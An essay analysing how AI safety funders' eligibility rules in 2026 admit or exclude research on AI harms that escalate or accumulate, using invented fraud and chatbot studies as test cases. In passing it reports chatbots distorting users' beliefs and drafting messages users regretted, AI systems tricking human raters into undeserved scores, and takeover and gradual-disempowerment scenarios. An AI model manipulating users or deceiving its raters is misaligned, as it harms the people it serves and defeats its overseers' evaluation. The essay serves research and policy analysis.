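# How Funders' Eligibility Rules Shape Research on AI Harms That Escalate or Accumulate

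## What are intermediate AI harms, and how does research on them get funded?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people, and many researchers think it could one day damage whole societies or all of humanity. Intermediate harms lie between the two. They are already visible or expected soon, and although they are not catastrophic now, they could become far larger. Researchers who study any of these harms often depend on grants, and grantmakers usually decide which subjects to fund before they read any proposals. A subject can therefore go unfunded, however important it is, because no grantmaker has listed it.

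Take a harm that is small for each person. After a quarrel, someone asks a chatbot what to write to a partner, sends the answer word for word and later wishes they hadn't. Nobody would call that a catastrophe. But the maker of ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and a harm that reached 1 in 10,000 of them would reach 120,000 people a week. (The 1 in 10,000 is an invented rate, there only to show the scale.)

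Few measured rates of these harms exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form, a serious distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. This rate is per conversation, so it can't be converted into a number of people, and it mostly measures the potential for harm. The quarrel above is invented, but the researchers did find actual cases of this kind of harm, in which users sent messages the chatbot had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

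### Near-term, intermediate and catastrophic

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or groups, such as fraud or a discriminatory decision. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes damage on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. An intermediate harm is one that could grow from something tolerable into something much worse. These categories can overlap. For example, using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is a near-term harm, and it is also an intermediate harm if such frauds are becoming more damaging each year. Calling a harm intermediate always involves a prediction, so reasonable people can disagree about the label even when they agree on the current facts.

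Timing is a poor way to classify AI harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the usual labels are inaccurate, since "near-term" harms such as bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" ones such as failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade. They add that "near-term" can belittle people who prioritize those issues by suggesting that they are myopic, while "long-term" can flatter people who identify with it by implying that they are farsighted.

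The intermediate category was first defined by time. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as split between "presentists" and "futurists". Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted most commentary on the effects of AI into two clusters in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*. The larger cluster dealt with systems already in use or nearly so, and with liability, bias, privacy and transparency, while the smaller dealt with superintelligence and human survival. From their reading of the field, they judged that there was "a wide gap" between the two, though they admitted that it was risky to characterise the field as a whole.

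Parson and colleagues defined the middle range by two limits. At the near limit, AI works at so much larger a scale than present systems that its effects differ in kind. It might take power away from the people who now make decisions, or do what no single actor does today, such as coordinating activity the way a market does. At the far limit, people still develop and deploy AI, and to a substantial degree control it. Some of Parson and colleagues' examples, such as lost livelihoods and reputation scoring, were already causing concern in 2019 and looked likely to cause more.

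Baum returned to the subject in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which lists six scales on which near, medium and long term can differ: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. Presentists tend to stress feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists tend to stress capability and impact. Baum hypothesized that some period between the near and long term matters by both groups' standards. He also raised the opposite possibility, a "dead zone" too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. He found some support for the hypothesis in parts of four areas, including governance institutions and corporate AI development, and left other cases open. He based the analysis on each group's values and did not survey its members, so it remained unknown whether actual presentists and futurists would both take an interest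 in the medium term.

An intermediate AI harm may already be under way, but the main concern is how it could escalate or accumulate. This makes it different from a medium-term harm, which is defined by how far in the future it is expected. Research on intermediate harms can fall into a gap between funders, because one focused on present harms and another focused on future harms could each have a sensible reason to decline the same proposal.

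### Harms that escalate and harms that accumulate

A harm escalates when its individual instances become more severe, for example as AI systems become more capable. A harm accumulates when many small effects add up, or wear down an institution or an ability. The two invented cases below use numbers to show why the difference matters.

In the escalating case, one incident happens each year. The first does 1 unit of damage, and each later incident does twice as much as the one before. Total damage is 63 units after year 6 and passes 100 in year 7, when a 64-unit incident brings it to 127.

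In the accumulating case, every year adds exactly 10 units, while 5% of whatever has built up by the previous year fades away through recovery or repair. After $n$ years the stock is

$$S_n = 0.95\,S_{n-1} + 10 = 200\,(1 - 0.95^n), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

It reaches 97.3 in year 13 and passes 100 in year 14, although the yearly addition never rises.

| Year | Escalating: damage that year | Escalating: running total | Accumulating: added that year | Accumulating: stock |
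|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 37.1 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 10 | 60.3 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 10 | 80.3 |
| 14 | 8,192 | 16,383 | 10 | 102.5 |

No real harm doubles forever, and the last rows of the escalating case are mostly a warning about extrapolation. Year 4 is more useful. By then, a list of incidents shows damage of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the escalating harm, which is good reason to worry. The same kind of list for the accumulating harm shows 10 every year, and always will. Only measuring the stock would reveal the growth, and the stock may be something like public trust in the courts, which somebody has to measure early to provide a baseline.

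The stock levels off towards the yearly addition divided by the fading rate. At a fading rate of 5%, that limit is 200. At 10%, it is 100, and the stock never passes it. Whether an accumulating harm ever becomes serious can therefore depend entirely on the speed of recovery, which incident counts don't measure.

Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their Claude study. They argue that the effects they describe compound because a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, then makes the next decision in those circumstances. That seems plausible, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so their data cannot show it happening to anyone. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, they found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They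 acknowledge that this increase could reflect a change in who sends feedback rather than a change in the chatbot's effects.

### How small harms might end in catastrophe

The 100-unit mark is hypothetical, and passing it is not itself a catastrophe. Two theories try to explain how small harms could ruin a society.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis is that one abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, which gathers resources and resists interference until no humans are left. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience, until a triggering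 event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh takes the steps of the accumulative route from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. AI systems disturb different parts of society, such as the job market or the flow of news. The disturbances spread along the links between those parts and amplify each other where they meet. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself. In the accumulating case above, this means the 5% falls as the stock rises, and a stock that doesn't fade has no ceiling. Past some threshold, even a modest shock can bring down the whole system.

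Her illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, after AI-driven manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have each grown for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, unrest follows, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The example doesn't fit the theory neatly, because a simultaneous attack on three continents is not a modest shock, and because the cyberattacks become more sophisticated with each round, which is escalation. It describes an escalating harm striking a society that accumulating harms have already weakened.

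Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without anything like human extinction. She replies that no earlier civilisation was so tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but it did not end in irreversible collapse, which is the point in dispute. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. She replies that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring, with early warning signs and critical thresholds. She leaves setting those thresholds to other work, so the hypothesis does not yet include a figure at which a funder or regulator should become alarmed.

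The second theory does not depend on a triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers the economy, culture and the state. In Jedlička's (2026) summary in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces human labour and then human economic decisions, AI-made content changes the course of culture, and government becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI without democratic participation. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* highlights reasons this might happen without any AI plotting to seize power. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less incentive to look after their interests. Culture has historically had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but that constraint disappears once their work is unnecessary. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and people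 would lose the means to correct them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* concerns a permanent condition. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanence requires that surviving humans lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence on AI alone is not enough. A country that has handed most of its administration to AI, but could still take it back after an election, is suffering at most an intermediate harm. Later writers have blended the two theories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in terms close to Kasirzadeh's, as less severe disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event. Its example, however, is a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities.

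The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether this process would disempower everybody. People who lose their wages may still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Consumers with money will still shape culture through what they choose to watch and read. And if engineers have solved alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, it is hard to see how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control against their will. The post's rough guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the theory as stated, but a world in which a few dozen people hold nearly all power has also suffered damage on the scale of a society.

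### Would societies notice in time?

The main reply to both theories is that people notice slow harms and correct them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, while a gradual problem leaves time to understand it. People could also use powerful AI to help with the response, so on this view much of the work on gradual problems can wait.

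Jedlička uses sociology to make a similar reply. He argues that both theories include only positive feedback, which makes a risk grow, and leave out negative feedback, which would hold it back. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The history of technology gives more reason to expect movements and counter-movements, backlash, and countries that adopt AI at different speeds. In the invented accumulating case, this would mean that people raised the fading rate from 5% to 10% once they saw where things were heading. In the escalating case, a response that stopped the doubling after year 4 would hold each later incident at 8 units, and the total would not pass 100 until year 15.

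"Only positive feedback" slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's view. She draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks for research on the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. She and Jedlička disagree about how strong correction will be, and neither measures it.

Correction may often come late. Parson and colleagues describe an old difficulty in governing technology. Its effects are unclear early on, and by the time they are clear, too many people have an interest in carrying on. They call this a real tension but not an iron law. In the Claude data, conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for moderate or severe potential for harm received above-baseline approval ratings, so the most obvious warning, user complaints, may be missing. Even the sceptical post describes a version of this, in which most people come to prefer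 AI systems that play down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Correction can also be violent. Jedlička concludes that the anticipation of advanced AI may provoke some of the most consequential disruptions.

The argument that society will correct slow harms seems stronger for escalating harms than for accumulating ones. A series of worsening incidents attracts attention on its own, but when harm accumulates at a constant 10 units a year, someone has to measure the total before anyone can respond. The argument therefore can't, by itself, justify leaving slow harms unstudied, because correcting them depends on someone having studied them, and usually on someone having paid for the research.

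### How a grant gets made

A funder typically begins by choosing a cause area, a subject it will support with its own budget and staff. The staff then publish a request for proposals, a public call that lists the subjects and applicants they will consider. Someone checks each proposal against the call and sets aside those that don't qualify. Reviewers score and rank the rest, and the funder makes awards in rank order until the money runs out. An award may be a restricted grant, which the recipient can spend only on a named project, or general support, which it can spend on any of its work. Some funders skip the call and approach organisations they already know, in which case the choice of cause area largely determines which organisations they consider.

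A research topic can drop out at any of these steps, for different reasons. For example, a team might want to follow 2,000 chatbot users for five years to find out whether people who let a chatbot write their difficult messages become less able to write them unaided. The team might apply to a funder whose cause area is catastrophic risk from AI.

A sentence in the call such as "proposals must address catastrophic risk" is an eligibility rule, a stated condition that a proposal must meet before the funder will consider it. If the staff think the study fails the condition, nobody scores it, however good it is.

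Suppose instead that relevance to catastrophic risk counts for 30% of a proposal's score and scientific quality for 70%. Relevance is then a selection criterion, a standard for ranking proposals that are already eligible. If the team gets 9 out of 10 for quality and 3 for relevance, and a rival gets 7 and 8, the team loses by 7.2 to 7.3. It would have won by 7.9 to 7.3 with a perfect 10 for quality, or by 7.8 to 7.2 with its original scores if relevance had counted for 20%.

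Or the funder might merely state a preference, writing in the call that it is "especially interested" in catastrophic risk. If reviewers use that preference only to break ties, the team wins easily on quality.

A criterion with enough weight works much like an eligibility rule. If the weight on relevance is raised to 60%, the study scores 5.8 even with a perfect mark for quality, and loses to the rival's 7.6. Applicants may also read "especially interested" as "only" and not apply. For research on intermediate harms, eligibility can also depend on which theory of catastrophe the reader accepts. A programme officer who finds the accumulative hypothesis convincing could treat the five-year study as work on catastrophic risk, while one who pictures catastrophe as a sudden takeover would exclude it under the same wording.

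### Exclusion, shortage and cause

People who argue about funding for AI research often overlook these distinctions. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who focus on present social harms complain that spending on existential risk diverts attention and funding from those harms. People on the other side sometimes dispute that this imbalance exists, and there is disagreement about how far one side's gain is the other's loss. These arguments involve at least three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

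A funder excludes a subject when its stated conditions rule that subject out. The evidence for exclusion is the wording of those conditions and how staff apply them. Even a clear case is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because another funder may be looking for research on the same subject.

A shortage means that little money reaches the subject. Judging whether the amount is small requires a standard of comparison, such as the size of the harm, the number of good proposals that went unfunded, or the funding for neighbouring subjects. Different standards can give different answers. A shortage can also occur without any exclusion. The five-year study might be eligible under every funder's rules and still go unfunded because its scores are always slightly too low.

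An eligibility rule caused a shortage of research on intermediate harms only if more money would have reached the subject without it, and the shortage may have other causes. Kasirzadeh attributes "the risk fragmentation problem", in which harms build up unnoticed between separate ways of classifying risk, to taxonomies and assessment methods that do not connect. Parson and colleagues observe that researchers approach AI according to their existing interests, skills and disciplines. If that explains the gap, a funder could remove its narrow rule and still receive much the same proposals. Funders may also write narrow calls because they have received few good proposals on intermediate harms. Rejected applications are poor evidence of a rule's effect, because a rule that effectively deters people from applying leaves few rejections to count.

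## What do private funders' rules let in and keep out?

Two invented proposals serve as examples below, because a funder's wording is easier to judge against a specific study. The fraud study would follow victims of voice-cloning scams to find out whether the typical loss is growing each year, which would be an escalating harm. The chatbot study, the five-year project described earlier, would follow 2,000 users to find out whether people who let a chatbot write their difficult messages become less able to write them unaided, which would be an accumulating harm. No funder has ruled on either study, so all judgments here about their eligibility are interpretations of published conditions.

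Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen cause areas it supports.

### Two calls from one funder

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. It invited work in six areas: technical governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis, which includes working out how AI might cause a catastrophe. Its "ineligible subject areas" included any AI governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI".

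The funder then restated this condition in terms of scale, asking for proposals on impacts as large as those of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's related call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, defines "transformative" as progress that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A slow change can pass this test of size, since the Industrial Revolution itself took generations.

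The rest of the governance call is less encouraging to anyone who studies slow harms. Its introduction gives two examples of catastrophe, misuse by malicious people and loss of control over autonomous systems, and a later passage limits the call to risks "of the sort described above". But *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving's page for the fund that handles this subject, lists "drastic societal change" alongside misuse and loss of control as a danger to civilisation. The chatbot team could therefore find conflicting signals on the funder's pages about whether its work fits.

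The call also said that Coefficient was "primarily" seeking work in the six areas and would consider exceptional proposals outside them, but only if they were relevant to mitigating catastrophic risks. I think the funder's interest in work that helps to "characterize" catastrophic risks would have been more useful to both studies, since it included checking the evidence for an important claim about those risks.

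A project designed to test whether small harms can add up to a collapse is about catastrophic risk even if the answer is no.

Coefficient used relevance to catastrophe both to decide eligibility and to score applications. The first scoring criterion on its list was whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. The funder warned that it would rarely give feedback on initial applications, so a rejected team usually couldn't tell whether it had failed the eligibility rule or the scoring criterion.

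Coefficient's other call came from its global health staff on 19 June 2026 and closed on 21 August. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, programme officer Deena Mousa (2026) asked for work that would improve "health and economic outcomes for individuals in measurable ways" in a world that AI might transform. Arizona State University stressed to its researchers in *Funding Opportunity* (2026) that the call was not for building AI tools for particular health problems. Mousa ruled out projects that deploy AI directly in health, education or agriculture, which Coefficient supports through its regular grants. She also ruled out work "focused primarily" on catastrophic risks such as extinction, which she referred to the Navigating Transformative AI fund.

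This call left more room for research on accumulating harms than its title suggests. One of Mousa's examples of a fundable project was a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs in the most exposed poorer countries, which would measure a stock repeatedly over time. She also described a future in which automation shrinks the wages that poorer countries tax, weakening the finances of their health and welfare systems. But research needed a clear path to practical impact, for example by informing a particular upcoming decision.

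A method for verifying an international agreement on advanced AI fit only the governance call, and the outsourcing tracker fit only the health call. Other projects could satisfy both rules, because a project can have major relevance to catastrophe without focusing primarily on it. For example, research on how poor states could keep paying for hospitals as wages disappear might have qualified for both, if the applicant could argue that many states failing at once would be a catastrophe. But applicants could not choose between the calls, because the governance call closed 145 days before the health call opened.

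The fraud study had a reasonable chance under the health call. Stolen savings are an economic outcome and easy to measure. Mousa was also open to work on rich countries, although she expected poorer ones to be especially vulnerable. The team would still have needed to connect the fraud to transformative AI and name a decision the results would inform.

The chatbot study probably fitted neither call. The ability to write to one's partner unaided is neither a health nor an economic outcome, and the link to catastrophe depends on a disputed theory. The team might have qualified for the health call by adding a measure of depression, but depression would then have had to be a real part of the study. A project on falling trust in the courts would have had even more trouble, because Mousa asked for outcomes for individuals and a court is an institution. Harms that wear down institutions and abilities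 seem to fit neither call.

Coefficient could still fund them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*, staff find most opportunities through their own research and rarely fund unsolicited proposals that don't fit an open programme. A staff member who wanted the chatbot study could look for a team to run it.

### Filters and favourite topics

In September 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, launched *Project Tailwind*, a call with a stricter test. It invites founders to start organisations that make AI safer, and in November it was still open, with no deadline. To manage the volume of submissions, the staff "automatically filter out" any that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, according to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They also filter out submissions that their systems flag as AI-generated. They don't explain whether a person or a program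 decides which submissions are directly related to catastrophic risks.

The word "directly" could exclude work on accumulating harms, because in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis small harms contribute to catastrophe only indirectly. For example, a founder might propose an observatory to track how well people reason, write and judge evidence without AI. The proposal would fit Tailwind's argument that AI lacks the safety institutions of other industries, for which Tailwind gives disease surveillance in medicine as one example. But it might still fail the filter before anyone considered that argument.

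Founders may propose ideas that are not on Tailwind's list, and Coefficient expects the best founders to have strong views of their own. But their ideas must still aim to reduce catastrophic risk, just as exceptional proposals to the governance call must stay on that call's subject.

Coefficient Giving's older *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, steered applicants more gently. It listed 21 research areas. The funder marked eight as favourites, said three would face a high bar, and expected to fund some work outside the list. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking by importance. "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI" was one of those three high-bar topics, so a theoretical paper on how harms accumulate would probably have been at a disadvantage.

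A study of an intermediate harm could still have qualified for that call by examining the harm's mechanism. One of the call's 21 research areas was the possibility that AI systems trick human raters into giving them scores they don't deserve. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in users' approval of potentially harmful conversations with Claude. A laboratory study of why people approve of such answers might have qualified as technical safety research, but a five-year study of how those answers affect people would not have.

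### Funders that draw the lines elsewhere

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divides its main grant round by values. The 2026 round, which closed on 22 April, had Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, each with its own reviewers. The Freedom Track focused on how to avoid concentrations of authority. The Fairness Track focused on how AI could empower the disempowered, and the fund warned of wealth and power concentrating among a few people while everyone else bears the harmful side effects.

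Applicants could flag a proposal for one of the special tracks, but reviewers on all three tracks could evaluate every eligible application, so a team that misjudged which track fit lost little. A team could have submitted the chatbot study without a claim about extinction or income, and the fraud study could have interested the Fairness Track's reviewers if the victims were mostly old or poor. Neither subject appears in the published questions, so this shows only that the rules allowed such studies.

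The Survival and Flourishing Fund created the tracks because values that one side of politics champions can lose out when reviewers look for bipartisan consensus, according to its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026). The fund also called the pursuit of freedom and fairness an "indispensable stepping-stone" to mitigating future risks to humanity. It therefore treats work on present inequality as a contribution to long-term safety, which is nearly the opposite of Coefficient's division between the two calls.

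In this round, an application was guaranteed evaluation only if one of the fund's "Speculators", trusted people with budgets for quick grants, had already approved a small award for it, called a Speculation Grant. The fund reports that over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this is not the share of all applicants who did. For example, if 1,000 teams apply, Speculators approve 200, and reviewers add 8 more directly, then 96% of the 208 evaluated applications have a Speculation Grant, although only 20% of the applicants got one. Speculators weigh the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning, so much of the effective rule depends on their judgment.

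The same fund ran a separate round on climate change, which closed on 10 June, and gave an unusually clear account of an accumulating harm. It described AI's present effect on the environment as tiny globally but said that much greater effects were plausible over the coming decades, many of them hard to measure or even imagine. Carbon emissions, however, were already visible and fairly easy to measure, which the fund gave as a reason to focus on them. By that standard, research on harm to people's abilities would do badly until someone had worked out how to measure the harm.

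The Freedom Track welcomed work on power concentration, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists it as an exclusion. The list belongs to a call on the safety of many AI agents acting for different people or companies. The foundation ran the call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others, and it closed in the second week of August 2026. The exclusion under that heading covers only technical measures against disparities in who can deploy agents with different capabilities, which the foundation describes as related to the call but "a distinct agenda". Another item excludes non-technical work, which would rule out a policy study of concentrated power.

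The foundation says it excluded subjects because other channels cover them, because they concern single agents, or because they are not technical enough. None of these reasons implies that power concentration is unimportant. The chatbot study would not qualify because it concerns people and one chatbot at a time. The fraud study might qualify if the criminals used teams of interacting agents and the researchers tested a technical defence under realistic conditions.

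Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, focuses on present-day issues. When the MacArthur Foundation announced the coalition in 2025, it listed five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security covered such things as driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The coalition's first open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September, covers all of these priorities except democracy and security. That seems to exclude the fraud study, though a union might qualify with a version about scams aimed at workers.

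The call doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but it doesn't exclude studies of harms that might become catastrophic. Researchers will find it harder to meet the requirement that communities set the goals and shape the design. The chatbot study would fit under education if students and teachers planned it themselves, but an ordinary university study with the same questions and measurements might not.

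Only one funder, the GTR AI Safety Fund, names the subject of the chatbot study almost exactly. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the fund in Berlin on 14 September 2026, and it takes applications all year round. According to Manifund's summary, it covers loss of control, cybersecurity, power concentration, international agreements, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior". The fund therefore treats a slow social harm as part of AI safety, alongside weapons and loss of control. The fraud study fits less clearly, perhaps under cybersecurity.

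EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and is also always open. Most of its grants aim to reduce catastrophic risk, but it also welcomes applications on "other implications" of transformative AI, such as flourishing futures and artificial sentience. It expects these to be a minority of grants because fewer people will apply for them. If that forecast is right, the small share would come partly from a shortage of applicants, although the forecast itself may also discourage people from applying. The only subject the fund excludes in writing is biosecurity and nuclear work unrelated to AI.

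The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, does name escalating harms in its rules. Manifund reports that in September 2026 the institute listed "escalating harms from advanced systems" among the priorities of its Digital Media Accelerator. However, the programme pays people who make media about AI safety, so the fraud team could get money for a video series but not for the study.

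### Money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, puts present and catastrophic harms in one programme. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, set out four initial areas in June 2026: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and AI's impact on young people. Zaremba described all four as combining "large, near-term risks" with the chance of immediate impact. In the last area, the foundation wants independent research on human connection, learning and development. The chatbot study would fit this closely if its participants were teenagers.

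Economic effects are part of the same agenda, but the OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme for them because of the scale of the transition. The foundation's home page describes the resilience programme more narrowly than Zaremba's essay does, giving its aim as "practical technical solutions". A reader who relied on that phrase alone would wrongly conclude that the programme excludes work such as a study of teenagers' friendships.

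The larger problem for researchers is how to apply, because as of 1 November Manifund had found no application route for the foundation's AI safety work. Zaremba's publication is therefore a statement of priorities, with no eligibility rule that a proposal could pass or fail. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) does report a grant round for community organisations, but those unrestricted grants were for exploring how AI could help communities get services, sustain the arts and support local journalism. A grantee could choose to spend the money on measuring harm, though the fund wasn't set up for that.

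OpenAI has directly funded research on young people. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a commentary on the company's role, says OpenAI accepted proposals from 8 September to 6 October on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. One criterion was whether a project could produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favoured AI companies. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says the company pledged more money in November for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children.

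The teenage call's age limit excludes the adult who quarrels with a partner and sends a reply written by a chatbot. Even a participant who joined at 15 would leave the age group three years into a five-year study, about when effects on adult relationships might start to show.

Anthropic's plans are more recent and less specific. On 18 October 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the initial pledge at $100 billion if Anthropic goes public at a value of $2 trillion.

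The only written restriction is that none of these shares may fund lobbying or political giving. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and its main example is labour market disruption. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in June that AI could disrupt work more severely and for longer than earlier technologies did. Job loss of that kind would be an accumulating harm, so the fund's best-developed example favours that type of harm.

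The fund won't necessarily pay for research on accumulating harms in general. Anthropic had separately committed money to studying AI's economic effects, and it presents the fund as a way to take bolder action, though Olson notes that it hasn't specified what that would involve. It plans to keep safety and interpretability research inside the company. The announcement doesn't call for proposals or list eligible subjects, so there is no rule yet for judging whether the fraud and chatbot studies would qualify.

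### Conditions about time and size

Short grants can exclude long studies even when the subject is eligible. Coefficient's health call usually offered two years of funding, and its governance call preferred to start new grantees with one or two years. Projects in its technical safety call typically ran for six months to two years. All three calls allowed for renewal or further applications, but a team can't promise 2,000 people a five-year study when its funding might not be renewed.

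Short grants especially hinder research on accumulating harms. In the earlier example of an accumulating harm, the stock after two years is 19.5 units if 5% fades each year and 19.0 if 10% does. No realistic survey could detect that difference, even though the slower-fading harm will eventually become twice as large as the other. The stocks are 45.2 and 41.0 units after five years, and 80.3 and 65.1 after ten. A two-year project could much more easily detect a harm that doubles every year.

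Grant size matters too. Grants from the Transformative AI Fund typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. Spread over 2,000 people and five years, the largest of these would come to $15 per person per year, which would have to cover staff pay. The fund says it supports early-stage work, so it would make sense to ask it to fund a pilot. The GTR fund suits the chatbot study better because it supports projects from initial research up to building an organisation over several years, but it doesn't publish grant sizes.

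### Exclusion and silence

In the table's last two columns, verdicts marked "written" come from the funders' own text, and the rest are inferences.

| Funder and programme | Date and status | Admits | Excludes in writing | Escalating harm (fraud study) | Accumulating harm (chatbot study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed 25 January 2026 | Six areas, plus exceptional proposals on catastrophic risk | Work without likely major relevance to global catastrophe | Out, unless tied to catastrophic misuse | Out, unless staff accept the accumulative route |
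| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | 19 June to 21 August 2026, closed | Measurable health and economic gains for individuals | Work primarily on catastrophe; direct deployment of AI | Possible, as an economic loss | Probably out; tracking job effects is in (written) |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Launched 9 September 2026, open in November | New organisations that reduce catastrophic AI risk | Anything not directly related to that risk | Out | Probably out |
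| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Closed 22 April 2026 | Survival and flourishing, freedom, fairness | No AI harm by name | Possible, through fairness | Possible; concentrated power is in (written) |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, multi-agent safety | Closed August 2026 | Technical work on systems of many agents | Power concentration, single-agent safety, non-technical work | Only if agents interact | Out |
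| Humanity AI, open call | Announced 10 September 2026 | Community-led work on education, labour or culture | No AI harm by name | Probably out | Possible, if a community leads it |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Launched 14 September 2026, open in November | Six areas, including gradual social effects | None in Manifund's summary | Possible, through cybersecurity | In (written) |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Launched August 2026, open | Mostly catastrophic risk; other implications welcome | Biosecurity and nuclear work unrelated to AI | Uncertain | Possible, as another implication |
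| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Set out June 2026, no application route | Pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | None; economic effects are handled separately | Uncertain, nearest to cybersecurity | In for young people (written); adults not mentioned |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund | Announced 18 October 2026, no application route | Possible large donations and direct payments | Lobbying and political giving | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; job disruption is an example (written) |

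Only Coefficient's written exclusions divide subjects by whether they are catastrophic. Its governance call and Tailwind require relevance to catastrophe, while its health call excludes work that is mainly about it. The other funders mostly exclude work for different reasons, such as its method or because it belongs to a neighbouring field, or don't mention the harm at all. Coefficient is therefore the best example of funders' rules separating present from catastrophic harms, and because it is so large, its rules may matter more than those of several other funders combined. But this split is not a general rule among private funders.

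If a funder's rules don't mention a topic, that is weaker evidence of ineligibility than an explicit exclusion, and how much weaker depends on the rest of the text. Humanity AI states that projects in its three areas are eligible, so leaving out security is close to excluding it. The Transformative AI Fund invites work on other implications and then gives "such as" examples, so leaving out chatbot dependence is very weak evidence that the topic is ineligible. Anthropic hasn't yet published any conditions for applicants, so researchers can't infer from its silence on fraud whether its fund would support work on the topic.

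Some exclusions are referrals to other programs, which help applicants only if those programs are open. Mousa referred catastrophic-risk work to another Coefficient fund, but that fund's governance call had already closed and its staff hadn't decided when to open another. A team that the Cooperative AI Foundation turned away in August over power concentration had missed the Freedom Track by more than three months, though it could have applied to GTR five weeks later.

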